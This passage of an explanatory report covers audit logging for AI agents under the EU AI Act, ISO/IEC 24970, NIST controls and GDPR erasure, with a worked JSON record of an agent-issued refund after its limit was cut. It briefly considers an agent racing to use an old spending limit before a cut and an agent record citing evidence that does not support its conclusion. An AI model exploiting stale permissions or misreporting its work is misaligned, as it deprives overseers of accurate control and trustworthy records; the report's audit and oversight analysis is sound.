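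METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after future incidents, including whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that this would require deep access and could take weeks or months. A developer would therefore have to keep its training records, as well as the records of the agent run that went wrong, until the investigators finished.

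## What the law requires to be logged, and what privacy limits

EU law will require companies to keep the logs of some AI systems for at least six months. But data protection law limits what those companies may record about people and how long they may keep it.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, border control and judging whether a person is creditworthy, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The bank's agent that refused a loan would count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably would not.

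Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- monitoring by the provider, the company that developed the system, after it reaches the market
- monitoring by the deployer, the company that uses it.

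For most systems, the Act does not specify which fields to log. According to *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act, a company has to work out which data to record based on its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a railway station with a watch list. Article 12(3) sets the minimum that logs for these systems must contain.

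| Question | What the log must contain | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| When? | Start and end of each use, with date and time | The time of each match |
| Because of what? | The reference database, and the input data that led to a match | Who put the person in the database, and why |
| By whom? | The people who verified the result | Whoever started the search |
| With what permission? | Nothing | The authorisation for the search |

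If the police run a face recognition system from 08:00 to 20:00, those two times are enough to record the period of use. The log can also leave out faces that matched nobody. This protects passers-by, but an auditor can't use the log to find out how often the system missed someone on the list. The log must, however, identify the people who verify a match. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

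*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a typical log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors does not satisfy even the general rule when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, none of which such a log records. The argument is plausible, since a deployer can hardly monitor a system without knowing who was supposed to check it. But it depends on an interpretation of general wording, and no regulator can enforce that interpretation until the duty applies.

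Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

Six months is a short time to keep logs for an audit. If a company made a decision on 4 March, it could delete the log on 4 September, and an auditor who arrived in October would find no record of it. The split between provider and deployer is also a problem. If an employer uses a vendor's software to screen job applications, each company keeps its own log, and none of these articles requires the two logs to share an identifier.

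The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

### ISO/IEC 24970

The Act leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal may presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The main candidate for logging is ISO/IEC 24970, from two international standards bodies.

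National members voted on ISO/IEC's draft standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. By June it had reached the final-draft stage, while a separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, had reached its enquiry stage (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The entry for the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, numbers the standard ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication in 2026, but still marks the European version as a final draft. An earlier catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists European publication for 14 June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the first duties apply.

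The final draft of the standard describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The information model, which defines the data in a log and how they relate, could help an auditor more than the rest of the standard, because she could compare logs from two vendors without first working out what each vendor means by "user" or "time". But companies are supposed to use the standard with a risk management system. If each company's own risk assessment determines which events matter, two companies can both follow the standard and log different events.

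### NIST's audit controls

American federal agencies and the cloud companies that sell to them must follow NIST's rule on the content of audit records. The rule does not require records to include an event's cause or the permission for it. Neighbouring controls in NIST's catalogue add several requirements.

Timestamps must come from the system's internal clock and either use UTC or show how far local time differs from it. The organisation chooses their granularity. The timestamp control sets no maximum clock error, unlike the EU's trading rules. The organisation also decides how long to keep records, but the period must be long enough to support later investigations and meet any legal duties.

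The non-repudiation control applies by default only to systems where a failure would do the most damage. It requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting on a person's behalf, performed certain actions, which the organisation selects. An AI assistant is such a process, but if it works under its user's login, the log can't prove which of them acted. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST specialists, says people commonly give agents their passwords or run them under their own accounts, and that both practices undermine non-repudiation.

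An optional addition to the rule on content limits the personal information in audit records to the elements that the organisation has identified in a privacy risk assessment. Under this addition, an agency that wants to put a customer's name in every envelope would have to justify doing so in that assessment.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has no separate audit rules for agents yet. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began by asking how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how an organisation could tie those actions back to a human authorisation (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It also asked which metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether that identity should be permanent or last only for one task.

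The proposed project would link each action to the agent's own identity, link the agent to a user, and track where prompts and input data came from. It would cover agents inside companies and would at first exclude outside agents from untrusted sources.

About 650 people and organisations replied to NIST by email, most attaching dozens of pages, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has since decided to include consumer uses. These are harder because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if they share a login. Most respondents favoured adapting existing standards, though some wanted to replace them. NIST is now looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated what.

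In mid-November 2026 the project was still at the comment stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of the comments, but the draft project description had not yet been published. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) The finished guide will not be binding, though the law firm Pillsbury observes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers demand.

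### Does an auditor need to know who the person is?

Srinivasan (2026) wants the law to go further and require traceability across agents. She points out that some of the necessary infrastructure is already being developed, including protocols that let agents from different companies communicate and OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording agents' actions. With such a rule, an auditor could trace a refund from one company to the next, but anyone else with access to the records could also track the customer across those companies.

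Flanagan considered this problem in December 2026, after an IETF meeting that included a session on AUDIT, the proposal for agent audit records that the IETF had turned down in July. She first asks why anyone wants to identify an agent. If an agent exceeds its user's budget, someone has to determine who pays, and it helps to know which parties took part, what authority they had and what they did. A website that only wants to serve agents more efficiently just needs to know that its visitor is an agent.

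Her main argument is that identity and authority are separate facts. The identity of the program that sent a request is of very little help in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also verify that an agent has the authority to act without identifying who granted it.

She also argues that an agent's activity can reveal more than a browsing history. The history might show that someone visited several airline websites, while their instruction to an agent might show that they need a flight under a certain price that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. An auditor needs to see that instruction, because it is the mandate. No one in the transaction needs all of it, but a company that could link the agent's requests across several services might be able to reconstruct it.

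*How to Count AIs* takes the stricter view that the law should tie every action by an AI to a human principal. The internet company Cloudflare gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise (retold in Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*). A personal assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. A shop can't prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, because it dealt only with Ezra. A bank that notices one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

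Four stable pseudonyms would let the bank block one client and keep serving the rest, so it doesn't need names. The shop needs a name only once there is a dispute, provided someone can then supply it. A workshop proposal described by AI Frontiers works this way, with each agent carrying identifiers that tie it to a responsible person or company without revealing who that is in every transaction. Cloudflare's framework, published in November 2026, has graduated levels of identification, so not every user has to disclose their identity.

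Flanagan is therefore right about the service that receives the request. But when an audit has to decide who pays, somebody must still be able to find the person. If the company that can match pseudonyms to people closes down or refuses to help, the auditor has only a pseudonym.

### What trace identifiers and delegation chains reveal

The fields that connect events can expose a person even if no record contains her name. In the privacy section of their IETF draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz list what an agent reveals when it passes these fields to another organisation.

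| Field | What the recipient can learn |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | That a larger task exists, and roughly how large it is |
| Delegation chain | The name or pseudonym of everyone who acted earlier |
| Parent identifiers | How the steps of the task fit together |

Suppose the traveller's careers agent finds the interview and asks a travel agent, also software, to book the flight. The airline receives the chain "user-731, careers-agent, travel-agent", and the second entry alone suggests she is looking for a job. If a clinic receives the same trace identifier when the careers agent moves her appointment, anyone who obtains the airline's and the clinic's logs can link the flight, the job search and the medical condition.

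Kühlewind and Birkholz insist that these concerns are real. Ordinary tracing systems use the same fields, and people already use their data to profile accounts and look for targets to attack. Even a transparency log that holds only hashes reveals when an interaction took place.

### Four remedies and their cost to the auditor

The agent's operator can give each service a separate identifier for the same task, so that the airline and the clinic have no shared identifier to match. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this for cases where nobody needs to correlate the services. They also suggest replacing the delegation chain at the organisation's boundary with an identifier that only the originating side can interpret.

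The auditor can then join the airline's log to the clinic's only with the operator's help. If the operator is the company under investigation, it could lose or alter its table of identifiers. A safer method is to compute each identifier from the trace identifier, the service's name and a secret key that the operator uses for only one task. At the start of the task, the operator deposits a hash of the key with an outsider. If the operator later gives the auditor the key, she can check it against the hash and recompute every identifier without learning anything about other tasks. The operator can still refuse to hand over the key.

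Even with separate identifiers, the airline and the clinic can match their records of the traveller if both store her email address. Precise timestamps help the auditor, but they also make this matching easier.

Alternatively, the operator can encrypt the trace identifier so that only one chosen auditor can decrypt it. The airline stores the encrypted identifier but cannot read it. Encrypting the same identifier twice must give different results, or the encrypted text would itself work as a shared identifier.

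This means choosing the auditor before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. A court or the traveller's own expert can't read the field without her help, and nobody can read it if she loses her key. To find one task in the airline's log, she has to decrypt the field in every record. The airline can't tell whether the field contains a real identifier or random characters. The auditor should therefore decrypt a sample every month, or she may not discover random characters until she needs the identifier.

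Records can also store hashes instead of content. Kühlewind and Birkholz want audit records to refer to tool outputs by hash where possible, and companies to be able to register only the hash of a conversation. The auditor then depends on someone having kept the text and being willing to produce it.

A plain hash may not protect privacy, because anyone with a list of 50,000 email addresses can hash them all in less than a second and see which one matches. The recorder should add a secret random value, called a salt, to the data before hashing it. The auditor then needs both the original text and the salt to check the hash.

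Finally, the operator can encrypt personal data and delete the key when it has to erase the data. No one can then read the data, but the encrypted text stays in place, so the hash chain remains intact. Agent Flight Recorder already encrypts each event with its own key, which makes this possible.

That loss is permanent for the auditor, who cannot tell a lawful deletion from the destruction of evidence. The company should therefore record each key deletion as a separate event, with the time, the actor and the reason. A refund record concerns both the customer and Maria, so if a single key covers the whole record, deleting it to erase the customer's data also destroys the evidence of what Maria did. Using separate keys for each person's fields avoids this, but the company then has many more keys to manage.

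### Append-only logs and the right to erasure

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs them. The company normally has a month to respond. The exceptions most relevant to logs cover data that the law obliges the company to keep and data that it needs for legal claims, but no exception covers data just because they are in a store that can't delete anything.

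Suppose an agent rejects a job application on 10 January 2028, and on 10 March the applicant asks the employer to erase all her data. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the employer must keep the agent's logs until at least 10 July. That duty probably counts as a legal obligation under the GDPR, which would allow the employer to refuse to erase them for now. This is not certain because the GDPR's exception depends on another law requiring the data, and the AI Act's six-month minimum in turn does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise.

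The exception would also cover only the logs that the Act requires. If the employer recorded more, such as the applicant's whole chat with the agent, it needs a separate reason to keep the extra records. After 10 July, it also needs a reason to keep the required logs. A likely discrimination claim may be a valid reason, but the mere possibility that an auditor will someday be interested is not.

If the employer has no such reason, it has to erase the data. In a simple hash chain, each link covers the full record, so once the record is gone the auditor can't recompute its link. She can still check the later links, but she can't tell whether the employer erased the record lawfully or removed it to hide a mistake. The employer can prevent this problem if it designs the log differently from the start:

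1. The recorder puts a pseudonym in the envelope and keeps the applicant's name in a separate table.
2. It stores the other personal data outside the chain and puts only their salted hash in the record.
3. Each link covers the envelope and this hash.
4. To erase the data, the employer deletes them, the salt and the entry in the table, and records that it has done so.

The chain still passes every check. The auditor can see which version of the agent rejected an application and when, what triggered the decision, and which permissions applied. But she can no longer find out whether the agent misread the applicant's qualifications or whether the applicant's surname affected the decision.

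Erasure can also distort the remaining data. Suppose the agent rejected 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 20% of the rejected applicants and 2% of the others later have their data erased. Full records remain for 400 rejected applicants and 490 others, so the rejection rate appears to be 45% instead of 50%. If the envelope includes the outcome, the auditor can still count all 1,000 decisions correctly.

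Even with the name deleted, the envelope is still personal data if the employer can match the time of the decision to an email in its archive. But in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't trace it to anyone. A salted hash in an outside transparency log may therefore be personal data for the employer but not for the log's operator. It is less certain that deleting encryption keys is enough, because the encrypted text still exists, and someone may find a copy of the key in a backup or break the encryption years later. It is safest to keep personal data, even in encrypted form, out of any store that doesn't allow deletion.

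An auditor wants to know who acted, but the CloudEvents specification warns against putting sensitive information in the envelope. The separate table can solve this problem too, since the envelope can contain pseudonyms for both Maria and the customer. The company then has to protect the table as carefully as the log and record every change to it, because anyone who can edit the table can make Maria's refund look like Tom's.

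Erasing records can harm the person they describe. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs the same records that another applicant wants deleted. Article 18 of the GDPR lets her require the employer to keep data it would otherwise delete, if she needs the data for a legal claim. She has to ask before the employer deletes the data, so the employer should tell applicants when it will delete the logs.

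## A complete envelope and an audit carried out with it

An envelope must let an auditor answer the four questions and still let the company erase personal data when it has to. The envelope below is meant to do both for a €300 refund that an imaginary online shop paid on 14 September 2026. The shop's payment gateway, a program that checks each refund against the shop's rules and then pays it, wrote most of the record. The shop keeps the payload, including the amount and the customer's details, outside the log.

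```json
{
  "source": "https://shop.example.com/payment-gateway",
  "id": "58213",
  "type": "com.example.refund.issued",
  "subject": "order/90417",
  "run": "gw-0914-a",
  "sequence": 4127,
  "operation_id": "refund/90417/1",
  "attempt": 1,
  "source_time": "2026-09-14T10:00:02.000Z",
  "clock": {
    "offset_estimate_ms": -5000,
    "error_bound_ms": 40,
    "sync_source": "time.example.com",
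    "last_sync": "2026-09-14T09:59:40.000Z"
  },
  "correlation_id": "R912",
  "causes": [
    {
      "source": "https://shop.example.com/refund-agent",
      "id": "3308",
      "role": "trigger"
    },
    {
      "source": "https://shop.example.com/fraud-checks",
      "id": "6120",
      "role": "condition"
    }
  ],
  "principal": { "kind": "organisation", "id": "example-shop" },
  "proposer": {
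    "kind": "agent",
    "id": "refund-agent/3.2",
    "model": "model-k, build 2026-08-20",
    "instance": "i-0533",
    "session": "s-6104"
  },
  "approver": "none",
  "executor": { "kind": "service", "id": "payment-gateway/8.1" },
  "account_used": "svc-refunds",
  "permission": {
    "exercised": "refunds:create",
    "limit_eur": 500,
    "policy_revision": "41",
    "snapshot_hash": "sha256:9f2c…",
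    "decision": "allow",
    "decided_at": "2026-09-14T10:00:01.900Z",
    "mandate": "message/s-6104/2"
  },
  "recorder": {
    "id": "payment-gateway/8.1",
    "copied": ["causes", "proposer.model", "proposer.session",
               "permission.mandate"]
  },
  "payload_hash": "sha256:41d7…",
  "ingestion_time": "2026-09-14T10:00:07.600Z",
  "store_position": 9920415,
  "previous_hash": "sha256:c08e…"
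}
```

| Field | Purpose | Added by |
|---|---|---|
| `source` | Where the event happened | Gateway |
| `id` | Identifies the record, together with `source` | Gateway |
| `type` | The kind of event | Gateway |
| `subject` | The order concerned | Gateway |
| `run` | Separates this run of the gateway from those before a restart | Gateway |
| `sequence` | Gives the order within the run and reveals gaps | Gateway |
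| `operation_id` | Stays the same for every attempt at this refund | Gateway |
| `attempt` | Which attempt this was | Gateway |
| `source_time` | When the refund happened, by the gateway's uncorrected clock | Gateway |
| `offset_estimate_ms` | How far that clock was ahead, or behind if negative | Gateway |
| `error_bound_ms` | How wrong the estimate can be | Gateway |
| `sync_source` | The time server behind the estimate | Gateway |
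| `last_sync` | When the gateway last consulted that server, by its own clock | Gateway |
| `correlation_id` | Groups all records about this complaint | Gateway |
| `causes` | The records that led to the refund, and the role of each | Gateway |
| `principal` | For whom the agent acted | Gateway |
| `proposer` | Who chose to pay, from product down to session | Gateway |
| `approver` | Who approved the refund, in this case nobody | Gateway |
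| `executor` | Who performed it, and so the actor in this record | Gateway |
| `account_used` | The login behind the payment | Gateway |
| `exercised` | The permission that the refund needed | Gateway |
| `limit_eur` | The limit that the gateway applied | Gateway |
| `policy_revision` | The version of the rules that it applied | Gateway |
| `snapshot_hash` | Leads to the stored copy of all effective permissions | Gateway |
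| `decision` | Whether the gateway allowed the refund | Gateway |
| `decided_at` | When it decided, by its own clock | Gateway |
| `mandate` | The message with the instruction | Gateway |
| `recorder.id` | Who wrote the record | Gateway |
| `recorder.copied` | Values that the recorder took from others | Gateway |
| `payload_hash` | Ties the payload to the record through a salted hash | Gateway |
| `ingestion_time` | When the record reached the store | **Store** |
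| `store_position` | Its place among all records in the store | **Store** |
| `previous_hash` | Ties it to the record before it in the store | **Store** |

The store should overwrite anything a sender puts in the last three fields. *Event Envelope Contract*, the specification of a small open-source project, similarly has the store add a position, a time and a hash, but the hash covers only the payload. If someone changed the actor from an agent to Maria, the hash would still match. The `previous_hash` field must therefore cover the whole preceding record, including the fields the store added.

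The envelope as printed takes up roughly 2 KB, so a million events a day would take up 2 GB. Much of it repeats from one record to the next. OpenTelemetry allows a data format to store a source's description once for a whole batch of records, and the shop could do the same with `executor` and `sync_source`. Anything that can change within a batch, such as the policy revision, should stay in each record.

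### What existing formats carry

The Agent Execution Record is Vispute and Kadam's format for agents. The table compares it with CloudEvents and its extensions, an OpenTelemetry log record, and the sample Action Record in Kühlewind and Birkholz's IETF draft. "None" means the format, or the published sample, has no named field for the value.

| Content | CloudEvents with extensions | OpenTelemetry log record | Agent Execution Record | IETF sample Action Record |
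|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | `source` and `id` | None | One per run and one per step | `event_id` |
| Sequence number | `sequence` | None | One per step | None |
| Source time | `time`, optional | `Timestamp`, optional | None | `timestamp` |
| Clock offset and bound | None | None | None | None |
| Observation or ingestion time | None, only the producer's `recordedtime` | `ObservedTimestamp`, by the collector's clock | None | None |
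| Causes | One, `causationid` | None, only trace and span | The run's trigger, and the step behind a change of plan | One, `parent_id` |
| Kind of actor | `authtype`, without a value for agents | None | `type` in the authority chain | `type` of the actor |
| Principal | None | None | `delegated_by` | `on_behalf_of` |
| Approver | None | None | None | None |
| Permissions | None | None | `permissions_scope`, once per run | `scope`, with its expiry |
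| Policy revision | None | None | A version number in the role's name | None |
| Decision | None | None | None | None |
| Recorder | None | The code that emitted the record | None | None |
| Hash of the previous record | None | None | None | None |

A producer can add most of what is missing. OpenTelemetry has an `Attributes` collection for further values, and CloudEvents accepts extra attributes, but another company's software can't interpret the additions without being told what they mean. CloudEvents attributes also hold single values, so a producer would have to write a list of causes as text. Even a single cause can be ambiguous without a `source`, because CloudEvents ids need to be unique only within one producer. A published example of the `causationid` extension gives the cause of a payment only as `order-123`.

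The CloudEvents fields for the actor are weak evidence. CloudEvents' *Add extension for auth context* (2023), the proposal that introduced them, describes them as "purely informational" and not a way to secure events. The actor's identifier is optional, partly because many cloud providers have none for a program that uses an API key. CloudEvents also has no field for the recorder, although CNCF allows a separate producer to create a record on behalf of the source. The audit log of Confluent, a company that runs data-streaming services, uses CloudEvents but puts the actor and the authorisation decision in the payload, so an auditor who could read only the envelopes would see neither.

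In the Agent Execution Record, the agent's software writes the envelope once, at the start of a run. The sample envelope, from an agent that investigates database faults, names the agent's version, its model, the version of its prompt, the team that delegated the work and the agent's permissions. It also lists the exact passages that entered the prompt, rather than everything the agent could have looked up, so an auditor looking for a cause has far fewer irrelevant passages to consider. But the envelope would still list a permission that a supervisor withdrew halfway through the run.

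A separate file lists the steps of the run and shows how many milliseconds each tool call took, but not when it ran. By default, Vispute and Kadam's software also deletes records after 14 days, or sooner once there are more than 50, unless someone marks them for keeping. That may suit engineers who compare recent runs, but auditors usually need the records later than that.

The IETF sample has one record for each action, so it can reflect changes in permissions. In it, agent-42 creates a calendar entry for user-123 at 10:00, with permission to write to the calendar until 11:00. The record has only one timestamp and one parent, the message that motivated the action. It gives the scope of the permission but not the version of the rules behind it. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names placeholders, and the future work they list would fill some of the gaps. They want the final record to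 separate the recorder's identity from the agent's, and suggest sending a reference to the current state of authorisation with each request. If services stored that reference, an auditor could use it much like a policy revision.

### A refund three seconds after the limit changed

The €300 refund shows why the extra fields matter. At 10:00:04 a manager cuts the agent's refund limit from €500 to €100, which changes the rules from revision 41 to revision 42. At 10:00:07 the gateway pays the agent's refund of €300, but it doesn't load revision 42 until 10:00:09. The gateway's clock is also 5 seconds slow. A fault prevents the gateway from correcting the clock, but it still measures the error against a time server.

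The auditor does not know any of this yet. She has four records.

| Record | Time stamped | Offset and bound | Corrected time | Ingestion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager cuts the limit (revision 42) | 10:00:04.000 | 0 ± 20 ms | 10:00:04.000 | 10:00:04.300 |
| Agent requests the refund | 10:00:06.800 | 0 ± 30 ms | 10:00:06.800 | 10:00:07.900 |
| Gateway pays under revision 41 | 10:00:02.000 | −5,000 ± 40 ms | 10:00:07.000 | 10:00:07.600 |
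| Gateway loads revision 42 | 10:00:04.000 | −5,000 ± 40 ms | 10:00:09.000 | 10:00:09.500 |

Suppose she first compares the stamped times in the manager's record and the gateway's two records. By these times, the refund came two seconds before the limit was cut from €500, and the gateway seems to have loaded the new rules at the moment the manager issued them. She finds no fault with anyone, and because the false times are consistent with each other, she sees no reason to look further.

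Correcting the clock reverses this conclusion. The offset is −5,000 ms, so subtracting it moves the refund five seconds later, to 10:00:07.000. The cut happened at 10:00:04.020 at the latest and the refund at 10:00:06.960 at the earliest, so the cut certainly came first. The agent obtained €300 when its limit was €100. If she stopped here, she would report that the agent had exceeded its limit.

The policy revision changes the verdict again. The gateway decided under revision 41, which allowed up to €500, and its later record shows that it loaded revision 42 two seconds after the refund. The agent's granted permission had fallen to €100, but its effective permission was still €500. The gateway applied an outdated rule, so the agent didn't bypass any control. Whether the five-second delay was too long depends on the company's policy. If the policy gives gateways ten seconds to load a change,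 everything worked as designed and the company accepted the risk. If a lower limit must take effect immediately, whoever maintains the gateway has a fault to repair.

She needs both the corrected time and the revision to reach this result. With revision 41 and the stamped time of 10:00:02, she would only confirm the first verdict, because 41 was the right revision at that moment. With the corrected time but no revision, she could not tell whether the gateway had the old rules or had the new ones and failed to enforce them. An engineer would look for these two faults in different places.

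If the gateway had not recorded its offset, an auditor could still have used the link to the cause to work out when the refund was paid. The agent's request left at 10:00:06.770 at the earliest, so the gateway can't have paid before then, whatever its clock read. Assuming the store's clock is right, the gateway also can't have paid after the record reached the store at 10:00:07.600. The refund therefore happened between those times, well after the cut.

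None of the four existing formats would have led the auditor straight to the third verdict. In CloudEvents and the IETF sample, she would have found a refund at 10:00:02 and nothing about the gateway's clock. An Agent Execution Record from a run that began at 09:50 would have listed the permissions from 09:50, so the limit would have appeared to be €500 throughout. OpenTelemetry might have given her a hint, because a collector on another machine would have observed the record at about 10:00:07, and she might have asked why it took five seconds to arrive.

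### What the cause and actor fields settle

Request 3308, from instance `i-0533` of the refund agent in session `s-6104`, triggered the refund. If a customer's complaint caused that request, the auditor can follow the links to the complaint and see that this was an ordinary case and not, for example, a payment set off by the manager's change. The second cause shows that the gateway also relied on a fraud check, so she can look at its result.

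The actor fields show that a model chose to pay the refund, no person approved it, and the gateway only carried it out. Without the proposer field, the auditor would have only the account name `svc-refunds`. The policy change needs its own envelope, with the manager recorded as the actor. From that record, the auditor can check whether the manager had the authority to change the limit.

But the envelope doesn't show whether the agent knew of the cut. The gateway's record would be the same whether the agent was unaware of the change or had read about the new limit and hurried to use the old one, though the second would worry the company far more. The policy change is missing from the agent's recorded causes, which suggests that the agent didn't know, but only if its harness recorded every input.

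The harness's record of the model call may help. If the call began at 10:00:03, its prompt was complete before the manager made the cut, and the agent could have had information about the cut only if someone had announced it beforehand. If the call began at 10:00:05, the auditor has to read the prompt and the results of any tool the agent had used by then, in case the agent had looked up its limit. She also needs evidence from outside the envelope. She has to compare the payload with the price of the order to find out whether €300 was the right amount, and ask the manager whether the cut should have applied to complaints the agent was already handling.

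### Automatic checks on incoming records

The store can run simple checks on each record as it arrives. In the third and fourth rows of the table below, "earliest" and "latest" refer to corrected times with their bounds.

| Check | Condition | Result for the €300 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Parents exist | Every entry in `causes` matches a stored record | Fails for 300 ms, until the agent's request arrives |
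| Delegation only narrows | A delegate's scope and limits lie within its delegator's | Does not apply, because no sub-agent took part |
| Causes come first | The earliest time of a cause is no later than the latest time of its effect | Passes, but would fail by 4.7 seconds without the offset |
| Events precede their records' arrival | The earliest source time is no later than the latest ingestion time | Passes |
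| No gaps | `sequence` rises by exactly 1 within a run | Passes, if record 4126 has arrived |
| Rules are current | The policy revision was the newest when the gateway decided | Fails, because revision 42 was 2.9 seconds old |
| Limit respected | The amount does not exceed the limit applied | Passes |

The check on the rules would have flagged this refund within seconds. The company can avoid an alarm after every change by allowing for the delay it has accepted.

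A failed check should mark a record but never keep it out of the store. The refund's record arrived 300 ms before the record of the request that caused it, so a store that rejected records with unknown parents would have discarded it. The store should wait, perhaps for an hour, before reporting a parent as missing.

The arrival check catches fast clocks but not slow ones. If the gateway's clock had been 5 seconds fast and the gateway had not recorded the offset, the refund would have carried the time 10:00:12 and reached the store more than four seconds before that time. A slow clock makes an event seem to take longer to arrive, as a slow network would. To detect one, the store can compare the delay with the gateway's usual delay or rely on the check that causes come before their effects.

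Kühlewind and Birkholz's samples are a useful test for the check on delegation, because they all carry the same trace identifier. At 10:01 agent-42 gives a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30. This permission passes the check on expiry, since agent-42's own permission runs until 11:00, but it fails on scope, because the only permission recorded for agent-42 at that point is for the calendar. A real agent might hold a second token for email, so the auditor would ask for that token before reporting a breach. The sample access token also expires on 14 May 2024, two years before the action it is supposed to authorise, which is easy to overlook because the token gives the time in seconds since 1970. These are only illustrations, but similar errors in real records would be just as hard to spot by eye.

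The store also has to repeat the delegation check whenever a permission changes. Suppose the refund agent had started a sub-agent at 09:58 with a limit of €200, when its own limit was €500. Once the refund agent's limit fell to €100 at 10:00:04, the sub-agent could pay twice as much as the agent that had started it. A check that runs only on new delegations would miss this, because no delegation took place at that moment.

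The values are worth checking as well as the structure. *Event Envelope Contract* allows three answers from a policy check (allow, deny or require an exception), but the project's software checks the field less strictly than its documentation specifies. A program could then record "refused" instead of "deny", and an auditor who searched for denials would miss that record. The specification also sensibly requires a resent event to match the original in its source, actor and links as well as its key. If a second attempt at the €300 refund arrived with the same operation identifier but a different proposer, the store should treat it as a conflict and keep both records.

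Records that pass all these checks can still support a false conclusion. In Vispute and Kadam's sample, the agent rules out a network failure, giving the reason "All nodes reachable" and citing its first step as evidence. That step exists and came before the conclusion, so the record would pass both checks on causes. But in that step the agent only looked up which addresses belong to a name, which doesn't involve contacting the machines at those addresses.
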